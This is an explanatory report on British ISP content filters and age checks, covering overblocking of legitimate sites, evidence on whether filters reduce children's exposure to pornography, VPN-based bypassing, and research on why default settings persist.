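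In meetings with Open Rights Group, the providers put their error rate at 0.01 per cent. At that rate, the example above would have only 99 wrong blocks alongside 6,000 correct ones, so the number of mistakes depends heavily on the disputed rate. The same rate would mean about 2,300 mistakes among the 23 million sites that the project had tested on BT's network.

The providers' figure is probably too low. Open Rights Group searched its database for words related to weddings and found 1,718 sites that at least one provider was still blocking. Nobody had checked all of these by hand, and some of the blocks may have been correct, but weddings are only one trade. The group also tested about 9,000 websites of Scottish charities and found around 50 that at least one provider blocked. Hardly any charity belongs on a blocklist, so this rate of 0.6 per cent is closer to a true error rate. It is near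 the top of Rowe and King's range. However, a few of the 50 may have been blocked correctly because they discussed alcohol or drugs, and counting blocks by any provider raises the figure.

These are all rates per website. A household spends most of its time on a few popular sites, which suppliers have had good reason to classify correctly, so it would run into a wrongly blocked site far less often than a random sample of the web suggests. This doesn't reduce the harm to the owner of a small site that is wrongly blocked.

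### Which sites the filters got wrong

The filters mistakenly blocked some kinds of sites more often than others. Automated tools look for words and other features that unsuitable sites share, and a site that helps people with a problem uses much of the same vocabulary as a site that promotes it. For example, a rape crisis service has to write about sex and violence, and an addiction clinic has to name drugs.

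Open Rights Group found that British filters had blocked 59 support sites for domestic violence or sexual abuse at some point, and 14 were still blocked in 2019. Users of the tool reported 122 counselling and mental health sites, and providers unblocked 98. Forty of the reported sites served gay, bisexual and transgender communities. Filters meant to protect young people also blocked Scottish charities that serve them, including Say Women, which helps young women who have survived rape and abuse, and a Dundee project for under-25s with questions about their sexuality.

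Adults also lost access to sites offering help. BT and TalkTalk blocked two sites run by ADUS Healthcare, which treats addiction. Sky, Three and EE blocked the site of Michael Stock, a sex and relationship therapist. Some of Stock's clients come to him because they fear they will commit a sexual offence. He said people could take up to three years to contact someone like him, and that a blocked page might put them off again for a long time.

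Other mistakes had no such logic. The filters blocked a homelessness charity, a church in Woking and sellers of concrete. They repeatedly blocked drain-cleaning firms, perhaps because the firms advertise "unblocking", a word that also appears on sites for getting round filters. Open Rights Group found 34 blocked sites with addresses ending in .sch.uk, which only British schools can register, and 24 were still blocked in March 2019. Half of those blocks came from BT's Strict filter, which is meant for homes with younger children.

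A wrong block can also break a site that the filter allows. Many websites and apps load pictures or code from a separate address that visitors never see. If the filter blocks that address, the page opens with parts missing and no notice explaining why. One app company told Open Rights Group that it had to move its services to new addresses because filters were costing it business.

The group's totals include complaints about the rules themselves, not just mistakes in applying them. Nearly all the websites of the Campaign for Real Ale, a beer drinkers' organisation, were blocked by at least one filter, which is not overblocking if the provider's rules cover alcohol. But decisions under the rules were also inconsistent. BT and TalkTalk agreed to unblock one pub's website but refused to unblock a similar one for a pub less than 30 miles away.

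### Getting a site unblocked

A wrong block does less damage if somebody notices it and the provider corrects it quickly. In Britain, the first obstacle for site owners was finding out that they were blocked. Philip Raby, who sells and services Porsches, learned that O2 was blocking his website only when a customer told him. Site owners often use a different provider from the one blocking them, so they don't see the block on their own connection. O2 was the only provider with a public page for checking whether a site was blocked, and it took that page down for over a year from late 2013 after journalists used it.

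The problem was already known in the United States. Woznicki (2002), in *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*, reported that organisations posting medical information were usually unaware that filters blocked them. Caroline Richardson, who led the 2002 study, proposed a single website where people could check whether a site was blocked. The filter company N2H2 replied that it already offered its own checking service, but a health charity would have had to check with every supplier separately. Twelve years later, Blocked provided roughly the service Richardson had proposed, for British filters.

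Owners who did find out then had to persuade the provider to unblock their site. Blocked forwards unblocking requests to providers, and Open Rights Group tracked the outcomes. In 2018 replies took 8 days on average, but Virgin Media and Three averaged 11 days and Vodafone 21. Of 1,072 reports sent that year, 294 (27 per cent) went missing, and the group believed that 153 of those should have led to the site being unblocked. Some providers removed a block without telling the person who had complained.

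Rowe and King tried to measure the delay from the test results instead. The system retested each site only about every 45 days, so their data could not show quick corrections, but many blocks lasted through several rounds of testing. Vodafone's correction times clustered around 3,600 hours, or five months.

Human review did not always fix the mistake. Open Rights Group counted at least 39 review requests after which it believed the site was still misclassified. One provider insisted that Feeld, a dating app for people in open relationships, was pornography because it catered to "alternative sexual preferences", although the site contained no pornographic material.

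Only blocks by the mobile networks could be appealed to an outside body, the British Board of Film Classification. Few people used it, and its rulings did not reliably carry over to similar sites. The board had made clear that the networks should not block providers of virtual private networks, which encrypt a person's traffic and can get round a filter. Open Rights Group still found around 300 blocked sites related to such services that needed review, and these companies usually had to appeal individually. For blocks on broadband, customers and site owners had no such appeal, so the company that made the mistake, or its supplier, made the final decision.

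### Whether few complaints meant few errors

Providers and the government defended the filters by pointing to how few people complained. Internet Matters, a body backed by the four large broadband companies, had set up a central email address for reporting wrongly blocked sites. Britain's official working group on overblocking, which finished in 2015, reported that no site owner had used it. Complaints about the mobile networks were similarly rare.

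Open Rights Group replied that most people affected by wrong blocks never complain. A site's owner has to learn of the block, realise that a filter caused it, and find out where to report it. If one affected owner in 50 noticed and a quarter of those found where to report it, a thousand wrong blocks would produce five complaints. Visitors have even less reason to report a problem, since many assume the site was blocked for good reason. Rebecca Struthers, whose watchmaking business Virgin Media had blocked, said customers were more likely to trust the provider than a small firm like hers.

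In the group's own results, making errors easier to find and report produced far more reports. The central address had received no reports by 2015, but people sent 1,881 requests through Blocked from 2017 onwards, and more than 1,300 succeeded.

The providers have some grounds for arguing that these errors did little harm to the people affected. Only a little over a quarter of the requests in 2018 came from a site's owners or users. Many others came from volunteers looking for mistakes, whom the group had steered towards charities, advice lines and counselling. The group acknowledged that its data did not measure harm objectively. A wedding photographer's site with ten visitors a week may lose very little if only a few per cent of homes have switched the filter on.

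Neither the number of complaints nor the number of blocked sites shows how many people tried to reach a legitimate page and gave up. The providers were in a better position to find out, because their equipment handled every blocked request and they could have had people check a random sample. Rowe and King noted in 2015 that the companies did not report on their filters' accuracy.

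## Whether filters protected children and how often they were bypassed

A filter can block most of the pornographic sites on a tester's list and still make little difference to what a child sees, because the child may go online elsewhere, come across the material in an app the filter allows, or bypass the filter. Researchers have compared children in homes with and without filters to find out whether filters protect them.

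### Bad experiences online in 2015

In 2017, Przybylski and Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute published a British comparison, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents*. They used interviews that Ofcom carried out between April and June 2015 with 515 children aged 12 to 15 and, separately, with a parent or carer of each child. Parents said whether they used their broadband company's filter, and children said whether they had had any of seven bad experiences online in the past year.

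Parents said the filter was on in 115 homes and off in 277, and another 123 parents did not know. The main comparison covers the 372 families without missing answers. In those families, 62 children (17 per cent) reported at least one bad experience. The researchers had expected fewer in the filtered homes, but the counts were higher there.

| Reported by the child | No filter (264 homes) | Filter (108 homes) |
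|---|---|---|
| Any of the seven experiences | 38 (14%) | 24 (22%) |
| A stranger wanting to be friends | 21 (8%) | 13 (12%) |
| Something scary or troubling | 8 (3%) | 6 (6%) |
| Something sexual that made them uncomfortable | 5 (2%) | 5 (5%) |
| Pressure to send photos or information | 3 (1%) | 5 (5%) |

The gap between 14 and 22 per cent may be due to chance. If filters had no connection with bad experiences, a gap this large would still occur about 7 times in 100. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1 point in the filters' favour to 17 points against them.

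Przybylski and Nash also compared how well the answers fitted two explanations, that filters had no connection with bad experiences or that they did. They required odds of at least 3 to 1 before favouring either. The odds met that threshold in favour of no connection for six of the seven experiences. For the overall measure they were only 1.4 to 1, so the claim of "convincing evidence" that filters were not effective is too strong for that result.

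A bigger problem is that the list of experiences includes a stranger's friend request, impersonation and a stolen password, which a filter that blocks websites cannot stop. A filter might block troubling videos and sexual material, but only 10 of the 372 children reported sexual material that made them uncomfortable. The study is therefore weak evidence about pornography, the main thing parents wanted the filters to block.

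The researchers also expected filters to do less for children who knew how to turn them off. They found no sign of this, but only about a dozen such children lived in filtered homes.

### Sexual material in Europe and Britain

A year later the same researchers, Przybylski and Nash, asked about pornography directly. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* reported two studies. The first used a 2010 survey of 11- to 16-year-olds in 25 countries, nearly all in the European Union, with usable answers from 13,176 pairs of children and carers. The children wrote their answers on paper and sealed them in an envelope. The second was a new survey of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their carers, who stayed out of the room while the children answered.

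Both surveys asked children about four kinds of images or video, covering the past year in the European survey and the past six months in the British one.

| Seen by the child | Europe, no filter | Europe, filter | Britain, no filter | Britain, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17% | 12% | 36% | 32% |
| Someone's "private parts" | 12% | 8% | 26% | 26% |
| People having sex | 13% | 9% | 20% | 23% |
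| Violent sex | 4% | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Any of these | 23% | 16% | 39% | 39% |

In the European survey, children in filtered homes had seen less of every kind of material measured. To judge whether the difference mattered in practice, the researchers adapted a measure from medicine, the number of patients a doctor must treat for one extra patient to benefit. Their version is the number of households that must use a filter for one extra child to avoid the material, which equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between children in filtered and unfiltered homes.

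In the bottom row, 23.2 per cent of children in unfiltered homes had seen at least one kind of material, against 16.5 per cent in filtered homes (before rounding). The difference is 6.7 children in every 100, or one child in about 15 households (100 ÷ 6.7). For the separate kinds of material, the number of households runs from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent sex. The often-quoted "17 to 77" is therefore a range across kinds of material, not a margin of error. Violent sex has the highest number mainly because few children had seen it, so a filter had few cases to prevent.

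Przybylski and Nash wanted fewer than 10 filtered households per child protected, a threshold used for medical treatments, and concluded that the effect was too small to matter. They also noted that filters explained less than half a per cent of the variation in who had seen sexual material. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018) repeated that point to the press. But the same answers show that children in filtered homes were 29 per cent less likely to have seen such material. The medical threshold can't settle whether 15 households per child is too many, because that depends on what a filter costs each household and how many sites it wrongly blocks.

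A more serious weakness of the European result is that the published comparison does not adjust for age. Parents used filters for 29 per cent of 11-year-olds but only 15 per cent of 16-year-olds. Younger children were also much less likely to have seen sexual material (8 per cent of 11-year-olds, against 35 per cent of 16-year-olds). If the age groups were equal in size and the filters had no effect, these differences would still produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between children with and without filters, nearly half of the 6.7 observed.

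The British study was a stricter test because the researchers registered their analysis publicly before collecting data, so they could not choose a flattering comparison afterwards. They found no protection from filters. Exposure to any sexual material was 39 per cent with and without a filter, and exposure to violent pornography was about twice as common in filtered homes.

Several differences between the surveys could explain why the small European benefit disappeared. All the British children were 14 or 15, which removed most of the effect of age. Children in 2018 also had more ways to see sexual material than children in 2010, especially on phones. And most parents who used filters in 2010 had sought them out, so they may have been stricter in other respects. By 2018 nearly half of the British parents said they used filters, some of which had come on automatically, so filter use was a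 weaker sign of how a family supervised its children.

The margin of error on the British comparison, about 6 points either way, is small enough to rule out the 10-point reduction the researchers had set as their target, but a reduction of 4 or 5 points is still consistent with the survey answers. Their statement that filters are "entirely ineffective" is therefore too strong, although a large benefit for teenagers of this age looks unlikely.

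### What these surveys cannot settle

All of these comparisons depend on people's own reports. Some parents will have been wrong about whether their filters were on, especially in 2015, when Sky was switching them on automatically. These mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they were. Children may also hide what they have seen, particularly from an adult interviewer.

Parents who turn on filters because they are worried are harder to account for. A parent who finds pornography on a child's phone may then turn on the filter. A survey a month later would count that child as having a filter and having seen pornography. This could explain why violent pornography was more common in the filtered British homes. It could also hide a real benefit of filters, if the children at highest risk were the most likely to get them.

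The surveys did not record where or how often children saw the material. A child whose home filter worked perfectly may still have seen it on a friend's phone. The surveys also counted a child who saw one naked picture the same as one who watched pornography every day. Some of what children reported may have been legal health information or a music video.

The youngest children in either paper were 11, so neither paper shows whether filters help younger children more. Filters might, because a 7-year-old is more likely to come across pornography by accident, has fewer devices and is less able to get round a block.

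Przybylski and Nash called for a randomised trial, in which researchers would randomly choose which households got filters. Sky had a good opportunity to run one in 2015. It was already going to contact its undecided customers, so it could have switched on their filters in a random order and compared the children in the early and late groups.

### Why parents still called filters useful

Ofcom's *Children and parents* (2015) found that 97 per cent of parents called their provider's filter useful, and around three in four of these parents also said that it blocked the right amount. The Oxford studies do not contradict these findings, because parents and researchers were judging different things.

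A parent can see a blocked page but usually cannot see what a child watches elsewhere. If a filter stopped a child from opening pornography at home 20 times, but the child saw one video at school, the parent would have good reason to call the filter useful, while a survey would count the child as having seen pornography. The 97 per cent also includes parents of children as young as 5, and neither Oxford paper covered children that young. Some parents may also have valued the reassurance, whether or not it was justified.

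In the same survey, 26 per cent of parents with a provider's filter thought their child could get round it. Since 97 per cent called the filter useful, at least 23 per cent must have held both views. A filter that a determined teenager can get round may still stop a younger brother or sister from reaching blocked sites.

### How many children got round home filters

Most of the early figures are self-reports from 12- to 15-year-olds. In Ofcom's report of January 2014, 18 per cent said they knew how to disable filters and 6 per cent said they had done so in the past year, according to The Independent. A year later the figures were 11 and 3 per cent, ISPreview reported. In 2015 about one in ten knew how to disable a filter. That year, 6 per cent knew how to use a web proxy or virtual private network (VPN) and only 1 per cent admitted using one, according to ISPreview.

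These are shares of all 12- to 15-year-olds, including the many who had no filter to disable. If a quarter of them had a filter, 3 per cent of the whole group would be 12 per cent of those with one. Some children may also have disabled a filter without admitting it.

Parents were more likely to think their child could bypass a filter than children were to say they could. Among the 12- to 15-year-olds in filtered homes whom Przybylski and Nash studied, about 11 per cent said they could turn off filters. In the same year, 26 per cent of parents thought their child could get round the filter, and many of these parents had younger children. Either parents overestimated their children or children underreported their skills. In Ofcom's *Children's Media Use and Attitudes Report 2016* (2016), the share of parents who thought their child could do it had fallen to 15 per cent. Of the parents who used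 none of the filters they knew about, only 5 per cent gave as a reason that filters wouldn't work or that their child would find a way round them.

Demonstrations showed that a capable person who wanted to bypass the filters could do so, but not how many children had the ability or the desire. In August 2007, soon after Australia launched NetAlert, a 16-year-old Melbourne schoolboy named Tom Wood showed a newspaper that he could get past one of NetAlert's free filters, which had taken him about half an hour. After its 2009 pilot, Enex concluded that a technically competent user could also get around filtering by internet providers.

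### Britain's age checks since July 2025

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. Most sites estimate the visitor's age from a photograph of their face or match the face to an identity document. The sites run the checks, so parents cannot turn them off. Adults must pass an age check to get access, as they must to remove the mobile networks' filters.

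Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months. By June 2026 the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all had age checks. Of the next 90, 54 had them and 10 had blocked British visitors, which left 26 open to anyone.

Ofcom placed tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and tracked each child for 28 days between October 2025 and March 2026. This avoids relying on children's memory and honesty, though the software could not detect what was on the screen.

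Eight per cent of the children visited a pornography site, counting any visit of a second or more. Half of them went only to sites with age checks, where they may have seen only a request to prove their age. The other half, 4 per cent of all the children, reached sites that showed pornography without a check and most likely saw some. Almost nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests children were often moving from one site to the next.

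Four per cent of 701 is only about 28 children, and one child accounted for more than half of the time the group spent on pornography sites. Ofcom removed that child's data from the totals.

The 8 per cent alone does not show whether the checks reduced visits. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison covers just five children, who visited pornography sites both before and after the checks. Their visits to Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, fell from 122 to 8. But four of the five visited more sites than before, and one 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 sites.

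Traffic from users of all ages followed a similar pattern. Estimated visits to pornography sites that introduced checks fell sharply, while visits to sites without checks held steady overall, though they rose at 10 of the 17 such sites that Ofcom analysed. Ofcom concluded that the checks worked on individual sites but not yet across the sector. This conclusion is fair, although evidence that the checks kept children out of individual sites is still limited.

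Age checks were less effective on other kinds of service. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds in a tracking panel spent time on dating services whose age checks were meant to exclude them. The panel had only about 128 people of that age.

In spring 2025, 70 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful material on social media in the previous four weeks, and 73 per cent did at the end of the year. The share who said something they thought inappropriate had upset or scared them fell from 29 to 24 per cent. Social networks must also find and remove harmful posts, so the lack of progress is not all due to weak age checks. But four of the nine networks Ofcom examined relied first on age prediction, which chatbots also use, and Ofcom doubted that it identified children reliably.

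Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Parents cannot exempt their children, so this is a fixed limit and not a default. VPN Trust (2026), a trade body for VPN companies, cites an observational study in the medical journal *BMJ* of the law's early effects on adolescents' social media use. Those effects are difficult to measure because the law began everywhere in Australia on the same day, so there is no comparison group of Australian under-16s not covered by the law. Researchers can instead compare under-16s with slightly older teenagers, or the same ages before and after the law began. Britain announced its own under-16 restrictions in June 2026 and expects them to start in spring 2027, so it will have only a short Australian record to learn from.

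### What the rise in VPN use shows

VPN use in Britain rose as soon as the age checks began. Ofcom estimates that 2.2 million people a day now use VPN apps on phones and tablets, up from 1.2 million before 25 July 2025. An earlier Ofcom estimate, based on another company's data, showed use doubling to about 1.5 million and then falling to 900,000 by November. The two estimates conflict on whether the rise lasted.

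Neither estimate includes users' ages, and adults also have a reason to use a VPN. It can make them appear to be abroad, so that they do not have to show a pornography site their face or passport. In Ofcom's survey of people aged 16 and over who use online pornography, 96 per cent of those who had ways of bypassing the age checks were concerned about their personal data.

Surveys of children give weak and conflicting evidence about how much they contributed to the rise in VPN use. Cawthorne (2025), in *New research from Childnet into VPNs*, wrote that "this spike cannot be attributed to children". Childnet, an online safety charity, had asked young VPN users when they started. Twenty-three per cent said within the last three months, and 21 per cent said a year ago. Childnet's *Young peoples use of VPNs* (2025) uses this small difference as its main evidence that children did not rush to VPNs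 in July.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because new VPN users were probably a small share of all children. About 21 per cent of the children had used a VPN, so if 23 per cent of those had started in the last three months, that is roughly 5 in every 100 children. Similarly, in October 2025, 4 per cent of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months.

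A government-commissioned survey, BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), is more consistent with a rise in children's VPN use. It covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of those who had ever used a VPN, 54 per cent had started within the past 12 months and 23 per cent in the year before that. People often remember events as more recent than they were, so these figures may exaggerate the rise.

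Children probably contributed to the rise, but no source shows how much. A child who starts using a VPN has not necessarily bypassed anything. The most common reason children gave BMG Research for using a VPN was to keep their activity private (30 per cent), and a quarter wanted to watch videos from other countries.

### How many children say they bypass age checks

Asking directly about bypassing gives much lower figures than asking about VPNs, unless the question includes the weakest checks. Internet Matters and Childnet produced the lowest estimates.

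| Survey | What children said they had done | Share of children asked |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Matters | Used a VPN to reach restricted content | just over 1% |
| Childnet, ages 8–17 | Used a VPN to see things not meant for their age | about 2% |
| Ofcom, ages 11–17 | Used a VPN in the past six months for content or features meant for older people | 5% |
| Ofcom, ages 13–17 | Got round a highly effective check in the past year | 5% |
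| BMG Research, ages 11–17 | Used a VPN to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games | 7% |
| BMG Research, ages 11–17 | Got round an age check of any kind, ever | 39% |

The first two figures come from VPN Trust, whose members have an interest in low ones, but they are the two organisations' own results.

The 39 per cent figure is the most likely to mislead, because it covers a child's whole life online and includes checks that take the child's word for their age. BMG Research found that most of the bypassing involved these weaker checks. The figure is weak evidence of how often children bypass the stronger checks that the law now requires for pornography, which only 45 per cent of the children had ever encountered.

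The lower figures are probably too low, because children may not admit to breaking a rule, and a parent often sat nearby or passed them the device. The Gambling Commission's *What do young people really know about Virtual Private Networks (VPNs)?* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by asking indirectly. It gave 511 children a list of four activities and asked how many, but not which, their friends or other people their age had done recently. Another 509 children got the same list plus a fifth activity, using a VPN to gamble. The averages were 2.10 and 2.23, and the difference of 0.13 implies that about 13 per cent of children believed their peers had gambled this way.

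That is an estimate of what children believe. If one boy in a class gambles and everyone knows it, 30 children could truthfully count him. Using the same technique to ask about the child's own behaviour would give a better estimate of bypassing than any figure in the table.

Bypassing also does not explain most of the sexual material that children see. Among children surveyed by BMG Research who had got round a check and had recently seen explicit sexual content, 35 per cent said they had seen it solely after getting round a check. Among 13- to 17-year-olds who had seen such content, 40 per cent came across it while scrolling and 25 per cent were searching for it. A network-level filter would miss much of what children come across while scrolling inside apps.

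### Who gets round the checks

In the BMG Research survey, 43 per cent of children aged 13 to 17 had got round some kind of age check, compared with 28 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds. The figure was 56 per cent for children who had used a VPN and 71 per cent for those who had set one up themselves. Age explains only part of these differences. Skill may matter, but so may motive, since a child who wants to reach restricted material has more reason to learn how to get round the checks.

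Internet Matters found that boys were about twice as likely as girls to have used a VPN (10 per cent against 5 per cent). BMG Research found that VPN use was higher in better-off households (31 per cent, against 20 per cent in poorer ones) and in London (37 per cent).

VPN use was highest among older teenagers who watch pornography. In February 2026, 87 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds who had used online pornography told Ofcom that they had used a VPN at some time, up from 78 per cent the previous September. These figures do not describe teenagers in general, but they suggest that the checks are weakest against the older teenagers who most want to get past them.

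Parents were often involved. Among children who had used a VPN, 43 per cent told BMG Research that a parent paid for it, and 22 per cent said a parent helped set it up. Ten per cent of those who had got round an age check had learned how from a parent or guardian. Some parents will have given permission deliberately, but not all. Where a parent had put a VPN on every device in the home, 20 per cent of the children who used one said they had no particular reason and just left it on. A parent who installs a VPN for privacy may therefore weaken the age checks for a child who never tried to avoid them.

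## Experiments on why defaults stick

Most of the customers whose filters Sky switched on kept them, and some children kept using a VPN only because a parent had installed it. Economists and psychologists have found the same tendency to stay with a default in pension plans, organ donation and shopping. Their experiments help explain why people keep defaults and when they don't.

### Three reasons people keep a default

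Researchers usually give three explanations, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. To change it, people have to find the setting, understand the options and perhaps fill in a form. Governments and companies can make this harder. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

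Even a small effort is easy to put off. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues describe a trial in which employees who had not joined a workplace pension received a postcard with a contribution rate and investments already filled in, which they only had to sign and post back. This card and a similar web page raised participation by 10 to 25 percentage points, even though anyone who did nothing still stayed out. Some employees may also have taken the filled-in choices as advice, so the saved effort may not explain the whole increase.

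Endorsement means that people read the default as a recommendation. The best evidence comes from a company that began automatically enrolling some employees in its pension plan and putting their money in a fund it had chosen. Employees the new policy did not cover then moved more of their savings into that fund. Their default had not changed, so saving effort cannot explain the move. They did not copy the default contribution rate, perhaps because people feel better able to judge how much they can save than which fund to buy. Endorsement also depends on trust. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

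Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have. Losses tend to feel worse than gains of the same size, so a change has to offer a lot to seem worthwhile. A parent may see turning a filter off as giving up protection if it started on, or turning it on as giving up access to websites if it started off. In one experiment, merely labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive.

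People may also keep a default because they never think about it. Carroll and colleagues tested this with a survey that researchers had posted to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's pension plan. Of the 123 who replied, and so must have thought about the plan, 3.3 per cent joined within four months, compared with 3.7 per cent of those who did not reply. Carroll and colleagues concluded that making people think about the plan has little effect. This is weak evidence, because only four of the people who replied joined. It is also of limited use for understanding filters, because many British parents had never heard of them.

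### Automatic enrolment in pensions

The best-known study of a default is by Madrian and Shea (2001), who examined a large American company's 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. New employees originally had to sign up, but the company later began enrolling them unless they declined. Madrian and Shea compared people hired before and after the change.

According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), participation was 50 per cent when employees had to sign up and 86 per cent when the company enrolled them, an increase of 36 points. Choi, Laibson and colleagues put the increase among new employees at 48 points. The larger figure probably comes from comparing employees with the same length of service, since those hired before the change had had more time to sign up themselves.

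Participation across the whole company rose by only 11 points in the first fifteen months because the policy did not cover existing employees. For a similar reason, Sky's take-up across all its customers was lower than its retention.

The default also affected how much people saved. In companies with automatic enrolment, about three-quarters of participants at first kept the contribution rate and investments their employer had picked. Most of these companies set the rate at only 2 or 3 per cent of pay, while employees who chose for themselves saved 7 per cent on average. Half of the people on these low rates took more than two years to change them. Automatic enrolment can therefore lead some people to save less than they otherwise would, even though it helps those who would have saved nothing.

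### Organ donation

In 2003 Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new American state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. The researchers told one group that new residents were not donors unless they opted in, and another that they were donors unless they opted out. A third group had to choose with no default.

Forty-two per cent of participants agreed to donate their organs under the opt-in rule, 82 per cent under the opt-out rule and 79 per cent when they had to choose. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the difference. Participants who had to choose agreed almost as often as those under the opt-out rule, which suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing. The decision was hypothetical and the sample was small.

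Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Between 4 and 28 per cent of people were registered organ donors in opt-in countries, while between 86 and almost 100 per cent counted as having agreed to donate in opt-out countries. Jachimowicz and colleagues say that a chart of these figures is prominent in teaching on the subject and seems to have influenced some countries' decisions to change their laws.

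The chart exaggerates the default's effect because the opt-out figures count everyone who did nothing as consenting. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations and found that, after adjusting for other differences between countries, the opt-out rule was associated with an increase of only about 16 per cent, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. Families can object, and hospitals need staff and equipment to carry out transplants. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), concludes that the consent rule is one of many factors and urges governments to invest in transplant services as well.

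### Making people choose

Carroll and colleagues studied active choice at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to hand in a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan. The company then replaced the form with a phone number employees could call to join, which turned an active choice into an opt-in. The company made the change for administrative convenience, so this was a natural experiment.

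The researchers compared 2,231 people hired between January and July 1997 with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998. Three months after starting, 69 per cent of the 1997 group, who had to answer, had joined, against 41 per cent of the 1998 group, who had to phone. The gap narrowed to 17 points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, as more of the 1998 group signed up. The 1998 group took thirty months to reach the level that the 1997 group had reached in three.

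Having to decide quickly does not seem to have made people choose carelessly. Employees who had to answer chose savings rates similar to those that comparable employees under the opt-in reached two and a half years later. Their rates also varied less once the researchers allowed for age, pay and other characteristics, whereas hasty guesses would probably have varied more.

The change from paper to telephone is harder to rule out, because Carroll and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the compulsory question. The company also made the plan more attractive in late 1997, for example by letting employees borrow from their savings. That should have raised enrolment in the second group, so the true effect of the question may have been larger than 28 points.

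Asking employees whether they wanted to join the pension plan worked partly because almost all of them answered. The form came in a packet with legally required tax and employment papers, and the personnel office chased people who forgot it. Only 5 per cent failed to return it, and the company counted them as declining. Most new Virgin Media customers, by contrast, never saw the question about filters. The result of an active choice also depends on what people want, and most of these employees wanted a pension once they had to decide.

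### How large the effect is across studies

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined the results of 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out, covering 73,675 people. More than half of those people came from one study. The researchers measured each effect as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. This allows comparisons between studies that measured different things, such as money saved and forms signed.

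The average *d* was 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, making an option the default increased the share of people who ended up with it by about 27 percentage points.

The 27-point average is a poor forecast for any particular default because results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction and 10 showed no clear effect. In the other two, fewer people ended up with the option when it was the default. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold stronger preferences about the environment, but they call this speculation.

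To find out which of the three mechanisms mattered most, two trained coders also read each study and rated how far its design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults worked better when the coders thought they looked like advice (endorsement) or like the status quo. Defaults with the highest endorsement rating had a *d* about 0.64 larger than those with the lowest, a difference almost as big as the average effect.

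The ratings for effort made no detectable difference, but effort may still matter. Few of the experiments varied how hard it was to switch, and none resembled Chile's change from a tick-box to a notarised statement. The coders were also guessing what other people had been thinking.

Averages like these can be too high if journals prefer to publish experiments that worked. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They warned that their tests are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

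Publication bias is a more serious problem for research on nudges in general. A nudge is any change to how a choice is presented that influences people without removing options, such as a reminder, a label or a default. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and got an average *d* of 0.43. A reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), estimated what the averages would have been if journals had published everything.

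| Type of nudge | Average *d* before correction | Average *d* after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The corrected figure for structure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues considered the evidence inconclusive. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure rose to 0.23 and the odds were about 3 to 1 in favour of some effect. Their title therefore describes the evidence on labels and reminders much better than the evidence on defaults. Szászi and colleagues made their own correction and found an average effect of about zero for all nudges, but they named defaults as an exception.

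Government trials also suggest that published averages are too high. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge experiments in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American government "nudge units" on 23 million people. The average increase in take-up was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the government trials. They attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the government trials changed letters and other messages, so they are weak evidence about defaults.

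The single average may be the wrong thing to argue about. The research-methods blog Data Colada used the average of 0.43 as a typical example of what is wrong with meta-analysis. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reanalysed the same 447 effects and traced the largest, a *d* of 3.08, to a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Many customers finished their plates, so the amounts they ate varied little, and dividing by that small variation produced a huge *d*. Calories eaten over the whole meal gave a *d* of about 0.8, but neither figure helps predict what a pension default will do.

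Replication Index also argues that an average near zero can hide many nudges that work. Using only the effects in the expected direction, it estimates an average of 0.37 after correction, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. The argument is a fair objection to the claim that nudges never work, but 0.37 is too high to expect from a new nudge, because leaving out the effects that went the wrong way raises the average.

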